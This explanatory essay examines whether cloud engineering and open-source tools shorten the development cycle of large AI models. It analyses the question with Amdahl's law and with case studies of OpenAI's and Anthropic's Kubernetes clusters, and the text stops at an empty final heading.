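# Do cloud-computing engineering and open-source tools speed up the development of large AI models?

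## What a development cycle consists of, and how to tell whether it got shorter

The development cycle of a large AI model is the calendar time from starting work on the model to releasing it. Large AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots and coding assistants, are neural networks with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers set these numbers by training. They feed the network a very large body of text in small pieces called tokens (roughly fragments of words), measure how badly it predicts the next token, and adjust the weights to improve the prediction slightly, repeating this hundreds of thousands of times. Training requires clusters of hundreds or thousands of accelerator chips, mostly Nvidia graphics processors (GPUs), and can take months.

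Much of what AI developers use comes from outside AI research or is free. Cloud providers worked out how to run software on huge numbers of unreliable machines, and AI developers adopted their methods. Programmers and companies publish training software that anyone may use, and some publish whole trained models. Engineers often credit these cloud methods and public releases with shortening development cycles. To test that claim, we need to know what a cycle contains, because a tool that speeds up one part of the work doesn't shorten the others.

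### From an empty cluster to a release

A team starts by obtaining a cluster, connecting and configuring it, gathering and cleaning the training data, and writing or adapting the software that spreads training across all the chips.

Small experiments come next. In an early account of its infrastructure, OpenAI describes a researcher trying an idea on a small problem, ideally with a result in less than an hour. Researchers move to larger datasets and more GPUs, with jobs that run for days, only when the idea shows promise. The time from having a research idea to seeing the result of an experiment on it is the iteration time, and developing a model takes many iterations. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on six models from the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes 54 training runs used to choose one setting, the batch size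 for the largest model (how much text the network processes between adjustments). The team tried two batch sizes on three small networks, with nine learning rates for each combination. It halved the batch size as a result.

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which the model learns from a very large body of data. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), a study of 14 open language-model projects, describes it as the most resource-intensive stage. Pretraining produces checkpoints, which are saved copies of the run's state that let the team resume after a failure or move on to the next stage. How often to save a checkpoint is a trade-off that can be calculated with a formula.

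These runs rarely go smoothly, because machines break and training can go wrong even when every machine works. The K2-Horizon team rewound the pretraining of its largest model to an earlier checkpoint 40 times, once by 4,217 steps, usually after a sudden jump in the training error. Engineers measure the lost time with goodput, which *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection, defines as the time spent on training steps that are kept, divided by total run time. The report gives figures between 73.2% and 92.3%, so losing a tenth or a quarter of the run time is still normal.

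Post-training then shapes the pretrained model's abilities and behaviour. Developers train it further on demonstrations of good answers and with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes successful approaches more likely. Finally, they evaluate the model on benchmarks, check its safety, make it cheap to run, and release it.

Post-training cannot begin until pretraining ends, because it starts from the checkpoint that pretraining produces. Other work can overlap, as it did in the K2-Horizon project. Evaluation ran throughout, and the team split reinforcement learning for the largest model into five separate "experts" (for search, tool use and so on) that trained in parallel. Merging their weights into one model took a few minutes. The team also changed its data mixture partway through pretraining, which suggests that data work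 continued during the main run.

Durations for real models are hard to find, but the Allen Institute for AI published some. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) count about 56 days from the start of training to the evaluation of their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs. Pretraining, with two short follow-on stages, took about 47 days and post-training about nine. The total includes time lost to crashes. One batch of post-training runs needed about 18 hours of computing but took several days because the cluster was unstable, and the reinforcement learning lost at least one day out of roughly five.

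The 56 days still leave out part of the development cycle. According to a footnote, the team developed its recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer and then applied it quickly to the large one, so the count excludes the experiments that produced the recipe. *K2-Horizon* similarly omits from its timeline the time between stages spent on data preparation, comparison experiments and waiting in the queue for machines. Developers time their training runs but mostly don't record how long the rest of development takes.

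Spending gives a rough idea of how much of development happens outside the final run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate for the research group Epoch AI that the final runs of released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's research computing budget in 2024. For the smaller Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3% over roughly the following year. Experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models took most of the remainder. Spending is an imperfect measure of time, since a company can run many experiments at once, but these shares make it unlikely that most of the work lies in the final run. Denain and Wu add that experiments use their chips less efficiently than final runs do, because of waiting, failed jobs and debugging. Better tooling could plausibly reduce these problems.

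### Cloud engineering, open-source software and open weights

Cloud engineering means the methods that cloud providers developed to run software on many unreliable machines. Its basic unit is the container, a package holding a program and everything it needs, so that it runs the same way on any machine. This matters for AI because, as CNCF's *Cloud Native AI White Paper* points out, different models often need different and conflicting supporting software; containers keep the conflicting versions apart. (CNCF is the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, the industry body that looks after Kubernetes and related projects.)

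Kubernetes is open-source software, first released by Google, that places containers on a cluster's machines and restarts them when they fail. Each machine is called a node, and in an AI cluster it usually holds several accelerator chips. The smallest unit that Kubernetes schedules is a pod, which is one or more containers placed together on a node. Other parts of the system detect failing machines, replace them automatically, and provide shared storage that every node can reach.

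Engineers designed these cloud-computing tools for websites, which tolerate failures better than training runs do. A website that loses one of its hundred pods keeps running on the other ninety-nine. The chips in a large training run usually exchange results at every step, so if one drops out, the rest have to wait. For the same reason, a scheduler should start all parts of a job together or not at all, which engineers call gang scheduling. Otherwise half the job may occupy expensive chips while it waits for the other half.

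Automatic repair does not require Kubernetes. The K2-Horizon team ran its jobs with Slurm, an older scheduler common on scientific supercomputers, and wrapped it in its own tool that relaunches a failed run from the latest valid checkpoint. The team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps and copied finished ones to Amazon's cloud storage. Because a team can adopt these ideas without the products, it is harder to say what the products themselves contribute.

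Open-source software is code that anyone may read, change and redistribute. The two kinds that matter most for building models are frameworks and inference engines. A framework, such as PyTorch, is a library for writing and training neural networks. An inference engine runs a trained model efficiently to produce text. Developers need one after release and also during reinforcement learning, when the model has to generate attempts before they can be scored.

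Open weights are a model's learned parameters, published for download, often without the training code or data. Reflection released Beam in this form. The Olmo and K2-Horizon teams also published data, code and intermediate checkpoints, which Ettinger and colleagues call a fully open release. An open framework saves a team from writing code, mainly at the start of the cycle. Open weights can let a team skip pretraining and begin with post-training, though it then has to accept someone else's choices.

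### The claim

*A Berkeley View of Systems Challenges for AI* (Stoica, Song and colleagues, 2017) makes an early version of the claim. It attributes AI's recent progress to a "perfect storm" of massive data, scalable computer and software systems, and broad access to both. It says open-source software spared organisations the cost of building from scratch, and public clouds let researchers test algorithms "at a moment's notice" on many processors for a few thousand dollars. This describes how soon an experiment can start, but it includes no timings, and waiting for machines is only one part of a development cycle.

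The stronger claim is that cloud engineering and open-source tools shorten the whole development cycle of large models. People who make this claim often cite evidence about iteration time or release cadence (the interval between a developer's successive releases), but neither measures the length of the whole cycle. For example, after releasing Olmo 3, the Allen Institute continued its best reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days and released the result as Olmo 3.1. The short gap between these releases did not reflect any faster development of a model from scratch.

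### What one faster stage can do for the whole

The arithmetic for this goes back to the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who was sceptical of machines with many processors. Amdahl (1967) observed that about 40% of the instructions in typical production computing were housekeeping that had to run in sequence. A dedicated machine might cut that by half, but hardly to a third. However fast the rest ran, the total could then improve only five- to sevenfold. His paper contains no equations; the formula that bears his name came later:

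overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time that an improvement affects, and s is the factor by which that share gets faster. However large s is, the overall speedup cannot exceed 1/(1 − p).

An invented cycle of 200 days has 40 days of setup and code, 70 of experiments, 60 of pretraining, and 30 of everything else. Suppose better recovery from failures raises the goodput of pretraining from 85% to 97%, the improvement that *Gemini* (2023) reports for Google's largest training job. The 60 days of pretraining contained 51 days of useful progress (60 × 0.85), which would now take about 52.6 days (51/0.97). In the formula, p is 0.3 and s is 0.97/0.85, about 1.14, so the overall speed-up is 1.04, which shortens the 200-day cycle by about a week.

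| Change | Stage affected | Whole cycle | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodput rises from 85% to 97% | Pretraining, 60 to 52.6 days | 192.6 days | 3.7% |
| Setup and code take half as long | Setup, 40 to 20 days | 180 days | 10% |
| Experiments take half as long | Experiments, 70 to 35 days | 165 days | 17.5% |
| The team starts from open weights and skips pretraining | Pretraining, 60 to 0 days | 140 days | 30% |

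Halving the setup time is less impressive than near-perfect goodput on thousands of chips, but in this example it saves more than twice as many days. The goodput gain is still worth having because it saves money, even if it saves little calendar time. At the $2 per GPU-hour that Ettinger and colleagues use for their own costs, running 1,024 GPUs for 7.4 fewer days saves about $365,000, and the saving grows in proportion to the size of the cluster.

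Halving the experiment stage looks like the best target short of skipping pretraining, but also the hardest to achieve with tools. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the reasoning of Amdahl's law to people working with AI agents, and treats the part of a task that needs fresh human thought as the fraction that more agents cannot speed up. Experiments on a new model also need such thought. If a researcher spends a day deciding what a result means, getting the result in ten minutes instead of an hour barely shortens the stage.

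The formula also assumes that the stages run one after another. When they overlap, the cycle takes as long as the longest chain of work that has to happen in order. In the K2-Horizon project, the merge had to wait for the slowest of five reinforcement-learning experts, so a tool that sped up only the others would have saved no days. Overlap usually makes the benefit smaller than the formula gives, though better tools can also create new overlaps, for instance by letting a team run experiments in parallel that it used to run in turn.

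### Four ways a reported saving can mislead

A reported speedup often applies to a single stage, and readers take it for the whole cycle. Ettinger and colleagues report that their improvements made reinforcement-learning training four times faster. Their final reinforcement-learning runs took about five days. If those runs had taken twenty days, the 56 days they timed from the start of training would have been 71. A fourfold speedup in that stage therefore makes the timed period about 1.27 times faster, and the full cycle speeds up by less. For chip design, Wang (2026) calculates in *Between Spark and Silicon* that if a stage takes a fifth of the total time, making it twenty times faster speeds up the whole by a factor of only 1.235.

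Many figures come from someone with a product to sell or a project to promote. Cloud companies publish accounts of satisfied customers, and they choose both the customers and the starting point for the comparison. CNCF, whose stated purpose is to spread these technologies, supports the value of its approach for AI partly by citing articles from cloud providers and AI companies. The figures may still be accurate. Wang discusses similar claims from chip-design vendors, one of which advertised a speedup of up to 50 times in a selected workflow. Wang sensibly advises that such claims deserve investigation, but that nobody should multiply them together or compare them directly, because the tasks, baselines and standards for accepting the result all differ.

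Hardly anyone builds the same large model twice, once with Kubernetes and once without. Developers can usually only compare their work before and after adopting such tools, and in between they have often bought newer chips, hired more people and learned from the previous attempt. CNCF writes that practitioners can now deliver better models "in days and weeks versus months", but it credits accelerator chips for the speedup. Outside events can also distort the comparison. All the training jobs for *Apertus 1.5* (2026), an open model trained on the Alps supercomputer in Switzerland, ran in containers. For about two weeks in the middle of the project, another workload needed the entire machine, so training could run only on nights and weekends. A simple before-and-after comparison would count that delay against the containers.

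Finally, developers may spend the time they save on a larger model. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) made this point about scientific computing at Sandia National Laboratories, where three programs ran more than 1,000 times faster on 1,024 processors, far beyond what Amdahl's argument seemed to allow. The explanation was that scientists with a bigger machine choose a finer grid or a longer simulation and let the run take as long as before.

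AI developers have let training runs get longer. Epoch AI estimates that the training time of frontier language models, those among the five largest by computing power when they appeared, has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. For notable models of all kinds since 2010, it puts the factor at 1.2. Pretraining did not get shorter over those years, even though cluster software improved a great deal. The tools may still have saved a lot of time, since without them the same models would have taken longer to train or been infeasible. A team whose model is still improving has a strong reason to spend any time it saves on more training instead of releasing early. Reflection trained Beam with reinforcement learning for four weeks on about 10,500 GPUs, and *Beam Model Technical Report* records that the model kept improving as the team added computing power, with no sign of a plateau.

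## OpenAI's move to Kubernetes, 2016 to 2021

The best-known figure for the time that cloud engineering saves in AI research comes from OpenAI, then a small non-profit lab. According to CNCF's *OpenAI* (2018), a customer case study, launching and scaling experiments "went from 2-3 months to 2-3 days" after the lab adopted Kubernetes. OpenAI's engineers also wrote more detailed and more critical accounts of the same clusters, which can be used to check the figure.

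### From rented machines to shared clusters

OpenAI first ran its big jobs directly on virtual machines rented from Amazon, each a share of a physical computer that behaves like a separate machine. It adopted Kubernetes in 2016, and OpenAI's *Infrastructure for deep learning* (2016) explains why. Kubernetes came with logging, monitoring and convenient tools that the lab would otherwise have had to build. Kubernetes had no good way to grow and shrink a cluster for large research jobs, so the engineers wrote an autoscaler, a program that does this. They found this easier than rebuilding everything else directly on Amazon's virtual machines.

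OpenAI needed an autoscaler because demand was uneven. Over a few weeks, one experiment grew from a single GPU to 60 and then to nearly 1,600. In a conference talk, *Building the Infrastructure that Powers the Future of AI*, OpenAI engineers Cheung and Schneider (2017) gave the example of a researcher who works on one processor core for two months and then needs 10,000 to meet a paper deadline. A cluster of fixed size would be either too small for the deadline or mostly idle the rest of the time.

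In early 2017 OpenAI moved its clusters to Azure, Microsoft's cloud, though that spring Cheung and Schneider still described a cluster spread over Azure, Amazon and the lab's own data centre. Schneider's *A Hands-on Look at Kubernetes with OpenAI* (ADMIN Magazine, 2017) reported that the lab had about 60 staff and that its clusters had up to 36,000 processor cores. OpenAI's *Scaling Kubernetes to 2,500 nodes* (2018) reported that the largest cluster had passed 2,500 nodes by January 2018, and its *Scaling Kubernetes to 7,500 nodes* (2021) described reaching 7,500 three years later. A 7,500-node cluster was unusually large at the time, though cloud providers have since built clusters of 100,000 nodes.

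### What happens when a researcher submits a job

Between 2016 and 2018, launching an experiment at OpenAI worked roughly like this:

1. The researcher writes some Python code and a short configuration giving the number and type of machines. Tools built by two OpenAI teams turn this into the specification that Kubernetes needs and send it to the cluster.
2. Kubernetes runs only containers, and building a new one after every small change to the code would waste the researcher's time. The tools therefore copy the code from the researcher's laptop into a standard container.
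3. The scheduler looks for nodes with enough free processors, memory and GPUs for each pod. By default it spreads pods evenly. OpenAI changed the rule so that pods fill the busiest nodes first, which leaves whole nodes free for large pods or for switching off.
4. If some pods still have nowhere to go, the autoscaler calculates which machines are missing and orders them from the cloud provider. When one Amazon region ran out of machines, it ordered from another.
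5. Each node downloads the container and starts it. The researcher watches the results arrive from a laptop.
6. When demand falls, the autoscaler stops sending work to the surplus nodes, lets the jobs on them finish, and gives the machines back.

Before moving to Kubernetes, OpenAI's video-games team ran experiments on the lab's development servers and on Google virtual machines that it managed itself, so it had more machines to look after whenever it scaled up. Christopher Berner, then OpenAI's head of infrastructure, told CNCF that after the move the team ran experiments ten times larger without much extra engineering. Teams could also run the same experiment on Azure or in the lab's own data centre, depending on which had free machines. This probably reduced waiting time too, though Berner gave no figure.

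Launching an experiment could still be slow. The container for OpenAI's project on the video game Dota was about 17 gigabytes and often took 30 minutes to download to a new node. Nodes downloaded one container at a time, so other containers had to wait. The engineers allowed parallel downloads and loaded common containers onto machines in advance. Schneider wrote in ADMIN Magazine that on large clusters, a new pod could also run for several minutes before Kubernetes made it reachable by the rest of the experiment. These delays took up much of the iteration time for researchers who hoped for a result within an hour.

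### "2-3 months to 2-3 days"

The famous figure appears in a statistics box in the case study, but Berner's own account is more modest. One researcher working on a new distributed training system needed two or three days to launch an experiment, then "a week or two" to expand it to hundreds of GPUs. Berner said this would previously have "easily been a couple of months of work".

So the box compares the old time for the whole task with the new time for its first part. A fair comparison would be a couple of months against a week or two. If we take a couple of months as 60 days, the work became about four to nine times faster, not thirty times as the headline implies. The headline also changes "a couple of months" to two or three, and it presents one researcher's experience as a general result. The Kubernetes project's website carries the same case study without the box, and its summary quotes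 Berner on the one researcher. *OpenAI scales deep learning experiments faster with Kubernetes from CNCF* reports that launch times fell "from months to days" and omits the week or two of scaling.

Berner's version is weak evidence too. Nobody did the same work the old way, so his comparison relies on his guess at how long that would have taken. The case study is also promotional, and it credits OpenAI's own launch tools and autoscaler along with Kubernetes, so their effects can't be separated.

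Still, a saving of weeks is believable for that kind of project, since setting up hundreds of machines by hand, connecting them and restarting whatever breaks could easily take a month. But most experiments don't involve building a new distributed training system, and later users of that system wouldn't have to repeat the couple of months of work.

The exaggeration makes little difference to the whole development cycle. In the invented 200-day cycle used earlier, setup and code took 40 days, and speeding up that stage would leave the other 160 days unchanged. If the stage became six times faster, in line with Berner's account, the whole cycle would speed up by a factor of 1.2. At the headline's thirty times, the factor would be 1.24.

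The figure also doesn't cover OpenAI's largest training jobs. According to both the case study and OpenAI's own account from January 2018, those jobs ran outside Kubernetes on virtual machines that OpenAI managed directly. Most experiments used Kubernetes, so the claim is about iteration time on small and medium-sized work. By 2021 the large jobs had moved to Kubernetes too, and OpenAI described its clusters as infrastructure for GPT-3, its large language model of 2020, and for the image models CLIP and DALL·E. OpenAI said a single large cluster let research teams "move faster and scale up without changing their code", but it published no timings. It had also switched to the PyTorch framework in 2020, which would make any before-and-after comparison harder.

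### The work behind the convenience

Researchers could launch jobs easily partly because a few engineers worked on problems that researchers never saw. When the cluster passed 500 nodes, commands began to time out because the small database in which Kubernetes records the cluster's state was writing to disks across the network. Moving it to disks inside the machines cut the delay on each write from 2 milliseconds to 0.2.

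Past 1,000 nodes, the delays returned, this time because monitoring programs on every node were overloading the central servers with requests. Later the database reached its default 2-gigabyte size limit and stopped accepting new entries. All the nodes then failed their health checks, which under the autoscaler's rules required shutting down every worker in the cluster. The engineers raised the limit and prevented the autoscaler from removing more than half the machines at once.

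Networking between pods was also slow. Two machines could exchange 10 to 15 gigabits per second directly, but pods on those machines reached only about 2, because their traffic passed through an extra software layer. Researchers who needed the speed had to turn off that layer for their pods.

Schneider concluded in ADMIN Magazine that Kubernetes was "not a panacea" and did not replace an experienced team of administrators. OpenAI's accounts don't include the hours its infrastructure team spent, so the net saving is unknown, but it was probably still large because one fix served every researcher.

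### Where training did not fit cloud practice

By 2021 OpenAI was using Kubernetes very differently from ordinary web companies, which use it to pack many small containers onto each machine. A large training job runs best when it has all of a machine's hardware to itself, so at OpenAI a single pod often filled a whole node, leaving little packing to do.

Load balancing, which spreads requests over identical copies of a website, was also mostly irrelevant because the pods in a training job have to exchange results with particular other pods. The pods looked up one another's addresses once at the start and communicated directly using MPI, a message-passing standard from scientific supercomputing.

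Autoscaling had been a main attraction in 2016, but OpenAI used it less as its clusters grew. New machines took time to start, and adding hundreds at once could overload the central servers. OpenAI had also committed in advance to paying for much of the capacity, so returning idle machines saved little. The engineers kept an autoscaler running because it was a convenient way to remove and replace broken machines. To stop it from removing idle machines too, they filled those machines with low-priority placeholder pods, called balloons, which the scheduler evicted whenever real work arrived.

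The most important difference was the effect of a failure. If any pod in a large MPI job died, the entire job halted and had to restart from its last checkpoint. Kubernetes could replace the pod, but the whole job still lost its work since that checkpoint. OpenAI therefore put a lot of effort into finding bad machines before running jobs on them.

Some of OpenAI's health checks ran constantly in the background, looking for full disks, network faults and GPU errors. A node that failed one received no new pods. After a more serious failure, the system also requested that running pods exit, and it shut the machine down once they had gone or after seven days at most. Because some GPU faults produce no error code, new nodes joined the cluster with a "preflight" taint, a mark that keeps ordinary pods off a node. Test pods then took exclusive control of the GPUs for seconds or minutes and ran them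 under heavy load. If the node passed, the test removed the taint, making the node available. OpenAI repeated these tests periodically on nodes already in service.

Taints also helped divide the cluster between teams. Researchers had found it hard to get the capacity they were entitled to, because Kubernetes lacked the fair-sharing features of traditional supercomputing schedulers. OpenAI wrote a service that tainted the right number of nodes for each team and exempted each team's jobs from the taints on its own nodes. Low-priority jobs could be exempted on all nodes, so one team could borrow another's idle machines without negotiating.

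### Two jobs and a deadlock

The default Kubernetes scheduler caused another problem. It placed pods individually and did not necessarily finish placing one job before starting on the next. If two experiments each needed all 100 nodes in a cluster, the scheduler might place 50 pods from each, filling every node. Neither experiment could start training without its other 50 pods, and neither would release the nodes it held, so all 100 machines would sit idle until somebody intervened.

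Gang scheduling prevents this with its all-or-nothing rule. OpenAI tried approaches that needed a custom scheduler, but these conflicted with how ordinary pods were placed. It settled on the coscheduling plugin, an add-on to the standard scheduler. A user labels the pods that belong together and sets the minimum number that must run. The scheduler finds places for the pods but doesn't start them until that many can run.

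The documentation for Kubernetes' *Coscheduling* plugin gives an example in which a cluster has room for three pods and a job requests six. If the job's minimum is set to three, three pods start, but if it is set to four, none start and the space stays free for other jobs. Each of the two experiments would have a minimum of 100 pods. If their priorities were equal, the one created first would get the whole cluster and the other would wait.

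Kubernetes (2025) announced the first built-in version of this feature in December 2025, almost five years after OpenAI described its fix. That version waits up to five minutes for a whole group of pods to fit. If they don't, it rejects all of them and frees the space they had reserved. Kubernetes (2026) promoted the feature to beta in September 2026, one step short of general release.

OpenAI's engineers said they had borrowed ideas from traditional job schedulers, which limits what we can learn about Kubernetes from their experience. They were comparing it with virtual machines managed by hand, not with a supercomputing scheduler such as Slurm, which the K2-Horizon team used for its large runs. The OpenAI case is decent evidence that a shared scheduling system saves researchers time, but weak evidence that the system had to be Kubernetes.

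### OpenAI's clusters since 2021

OpenAI's later disclosures deal mainly with the size and reliability of its clusters. Its report on a December 2024 outage, *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues*, mentions "hundreds of Kubernetes clusters globally". The outage had much the same cause as the trouble in 2018. A new monitoring service made every node send resource-intensive requests to its cluster's central servers, overloading them. Engineers identified the cause within minutes, but the overload locked them out of the system they needed to remove the service, and full recovery took more than four hours.

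Kubernetes also remains part of how OpenAI trains its models. In an undated job advert, *Software Engineer, Frontier Clusters Infrastructure*, OpenAI seeks engineers to run very large Kubernetes clusters for its most advanced training. Their tasks include writing software that lets a training job use several clusters as if they were one. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who keeps notes on OpenAI's infrastructure, records that the company trained GPT-4.5 on more than one cluster. The advert also gives cutting the time to restart a cluster "from hours to minutes" as an example of what the new engineer should achieve.

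The most detailed recent description comes from a 2026 talk by two OpenAI engineers, summarised in ZenML's *Scaling Multi-Node GPU Inference on Google Cloud with Kubernetes*. The talk mostly covers running finished models for users. OpenAI rents GPU machines from Google and attaches them to clusters whose central servers stay with its main cloud provider, so its other teams can use the new machines without changing how they work. Berner described a similar split in 2018, with the central servers in Azure and the GPU machines in OpenAI's own building.

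Newer hardware has made scheduling harder in one respect. In 2021 OpenAI could ignore which rack a pod ran on, because its network was equally fast everywhere. Nvidia's GB200 systems link 72 GPUs in 18 machines within a single rack, and OpenAI now has to place all the pods running one copy of a model on the same rack.

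## Anthropic's clusters on Amazon and Google, 2024 to 2026

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, leaves more of the work of running Kubernetes to its suppliers than OpenAI, whose engineers did much of it themselves. Amazon and Google run the central servers of Anthropic's clusters as a commercial service, and Anthropic's engineers build on top of that service.

Anthropic's *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and services* says the company uses Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia's GPUs. Zawya's *Amazon and Anthropic expand strategic collaboration*, from April 2026, describes an agreement that will give Anthropic up to 5 gigawatts of computing capacity from Amazon alone. Like OpenAI before it, Anthropic commits to capacity in advance, so it gains little from being able to add machines on demand. It needs help keeping an expensive fixed fleet busy and recovering quickly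 when parts of it break.

### Why Kubernetes breaks at very large sizes

The database of cluster state that gave OpenAI trouble past 500 nodes, etcd, has an entry for every node and pod. The scheduler writes to etcd when it places a pod, and there is another write when a node reports that a pod has started or died. Other programs constantly read these entries to check that the right things are running.

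By default etcd keeps three copies of the data on separate machines and accepts a change only after a majority of those machines have saved it. This protects the data if a machine fails, but it means adding copies doesn't speed up writes. The number of writes also grows with the cluster even when nobody launches anything, because each node must regularly renew a "lease", an entry showing that it is still running. Google engineers Massri and Różacki (2025) report in *How Google Does It* that a cluster of 130,000 nodes made 13,000 lease updates a second, or one from each node every ten seconds. A big job adds a burst of writes when its pods start.

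One solution is to split the machines into many smaller clusters. Jeedigunta, Kulkarni and Tripathi write in *Under the hood* that Amazon recommends this for general-purpose applications. Training is harder to split because thousands of chips work on one job. If the job spans several clusters, something has to coordinate scheduling and repairs across them, and training frameworks are often designed to have access to the whole cluster. Idle machines in one cluster also can't easily take work from another.

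Nova DasSarma, Anthropic's head of infrastructure, made the same argument in a talk at Amazon's December 2025 conference (automatic transcript in Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025*). Anthropic's largest training job runs inside a single cluster. DasSarma said that dividing one application between clusters means "you're just building Kubernetes on top of another Kubernetes".

### How Amazon and Google replaced the database

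Amazon kept etcd's commands but rebuilt most of the system behind them. It moved the job of keeping copies of the data in agreement to journal, an existing internal system that specialised in replicating data quickly and in order. Because journal now kept the permanent record, etcd could hold its own data in memory instead of on network disks. Amazon also gave the busiest types of entry separate databases, which raised the number of writes the system could handle by up to five times.

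Jeedigunta and colleagues tested the system on 100,000 nodes, which took 50 minutes to start. The scheduler placed up to 500 pods a second, enough to fill the cluster with one pod per node in under four minutes. When they simulated faults on 1,000 nodes, automatic repair replaced all of those nodes in less than five minutes, not including the time to restart a training job.

Google replaced etcd with a database that accepts the same commands but is based on Spanner, Google's own distributed database. *65,000 nodes and counting* (Bradstock and Różacki, 2024) announced support for clusters of 65,000 nodes. A year later, Google ran a cluster of 130,000 nodes, twice the size it officially supported, and started 130,000 pods in 3 minutes 40 seconds. In the same test, Kueue, an open-source add-on, evicted 39,000 low-priority pods in 93 seconds to make room for more important jobs. Kueue admits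 or evicts whole jobs, which matters on a cluster that researchers and paying customers share.

Google has since gone further. Bradstock and Singh (2026), in *What's new in GKE at Next '26*, announced a limited release of a system in which one set of central servers manages a million chips on 256,000 nodes, spread over several regions. Google Cloud's *GKE hypercluster* describes it as co-designed with Anthropic. (GKE is Google Kubernetes Engine, Google's commercial Kubernetes service. Amazon's equivalent is EKS.)

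These databases are private products, so open-source Kubernetes doesn't reach such sizes by itself, though Amazon and Google contributed some of their other improvements to the shared code. For a lab, the main benefit of the open standard at this scale is that tools written for ordinary Kubernetes still work.

Google's 2024 announcement also quoted James Bradbury, Anthropic's head of compute, who said the larger clusters provided the scale needed "to accelerate our pace of AI innovation". He gave no figure for the acceleration.

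### What Anthropic runs on Amazon

DasSarma said that EKS managed over 99% of Anthropic's capacity on Amazon, that the company had been using the very large cluster configuration for about six months, and that its containers were around 35 gigabytes. That is twice the size of the container that took OpenAI's nodes 30 minutes to download.

A container arrives in compressed layers, and a node has to download and unpack them before it can start work. Unpacking was the bottleneck at Anthropic. Amazon's software now spreads it over several processor cores, and the median time to fetch a container fell by almost five minutes. DasSarma didn't give the total before or after. The saving matters most when a node fails during a training run, because the rest of the job may have to wait while a replacement node fetches the container. With one such failure a day, saving five minutes each time would add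 up to five hours over two months. The actual saving may be smaller, since Anthropic also loads containers onto machines in advance.

Anthropic wrote its own scheduler, Cartographer, for its large training jobs. The standard Kubernetes scheduler places pods one at a time, so its work grows with the number of pods. Cartographer examines the whole cluster and places all of a job's pods together, known as gang scheduling, so its work grows with the number of jobs.

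Cartographer also places pods that exchange a lot of data close together on the network. DasSarma said this could make a difference of two to three times, and sometimes decide whether a job could run at all, but did not specify what became faster. If it was training itself, the gain would be far more important than anything else in the talk. It may equally have been communication, which takes up only part of each training step.

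Standard Kubernetes is moving in the same direction. Its September 2026 release added a way to specify where the parts of a large job should sit relative to each other in the network. DasSarma welcomed such work but wasn't sure Anthropic would switch to it. The company still uses the standard scheduler for jobs on ordinary processors, including data-processing jobs that span tens of thousands of nodes.

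Anthropic keeps its data in S3, Amazon's object storage, which holds files as separate items that programs fetch over the network. It mostly avoids parallel file systems, which let many machines read and write the same files at high speed but need someone to size and maintain them. This saves setup work and avoids another system that can break. Individual S3 requests can be slow, so a job's lead machine fetches data ahead of time into a buffer, which can hide delays of several seconds, and then sends it to the other machines. Total reading speed reached 5,000 gigabytes a second, up from 800 a year earlier, without Anthropic having to reserve storage capacity.

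Amazon's most prominent figure for Anthropic is harder to interpret. *Amazon EKS enables ultra scale AI/ML workloads with support for 100K nodes*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, reports that Anthropic's "end user latency KPIs" rose from an average of 35% to consistently above 90%. The chart beneath shows the percentage of write requests to the cluster's central servers that finished within 15 milliseconds, which is a narrower measure than response times for Claude's users or Anthropic's researchers.

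Those requests record, for example, where a pod should run, so making them faster helps a scheduler launch a big job. If a job needed 10,000 of them, made strictly one after another, saving 50 milliseconds on each would start the job about eight minutes sooner. Once training is under way, the chips exchange results directly and hardly involve the central servers, so faster writes do almost nothing for training speed.

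### Rewiring Google's chips for each job

Google's TPUs, or tensor processing units, are accelerator chips that Google designs itself. In the seventh generation, Ironwood, 64 chips on 16 machines form a "cube", and up to 144 cubes can work as one supercomputer of 9,216 chips. Chips inside a cube have direct links to their neighbours. The cubes are joined by optical switches, which can change the connections between fibres. A group of chips connected for a particular job is called a slice.

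The optical switches are useful because large groups of machines are rarely all healthy at once. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) reports that an Ironwood supercomputer has 2,304 host machines. If each one works 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, all of them will be working at once only about 10% of the time. The switches let the operator leave out a faulty cube and connect a healthy one, whereas with fixed wiring one broken machine could make a slice that depended on it unusable.

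Until recently, Google's Kubernetes service made poor use of this flexibility. Each slice had its own node pool, a group of machines with a fixed arrangement, and a job could run only on a pool whose arrangement matched. According to ZenML's *Scaling AI Training and Inference Infrastructure with GKE Dynamic Slicing on TPUs* (2026), a summary of a conference talk, creating a 16-machine pool failed if only 15 machines were healthy. If one machine in a pool of 128 failed, the whole pool had to be rebuilt. In 2024 Anthropic wrote a program called the Maximizer that repeatedly deleted unhealthy pools and tried to build the largest possible new ones from the working machines. Each pass over the fleet could take hours.

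Dynamic slicing separates the machines from the wiring. The operator sets up the cubes once, and the software joins them when a job arrives. At Anthropic this works as follows:

1. Anthropic's scheduler chooses free, healthy cubes and assigns the job's pods to their machines.
2. Another Anthropic program, Slice Manager, sees that the pods have no slice yet and files a request listing the cubes to connect.
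3. Google's software sets the optical switches so that the cubes form one network, and the job starts.
4. When the job ends, Slice Manager deletes the slice and the cubes become available again.

If a machine fails during the job, Slice Manager deletes the slice but leaves the pods running on the healthy cubes. It then requests a new slice that includes a spare cube and starts new pods on that cube, and the job reloads its last checkpoint. The failure makes 16 machines unavailable instead of the whole pool. Smaller jobs can share a cube, so a job that needs four machines no longer requires its own pool.

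Google engineers Vasudev and Pichika (2026) calculate in *Cluster-level reliability for trillion-parameter models on TPUs* that at least 130 of an Ironwood supercomputer's 144 cubes should be available for 95% of the month. A training run that uses 130 cubes leaves 14 for repairs, spares and smaller experiments.

### Thirty times faster, or five

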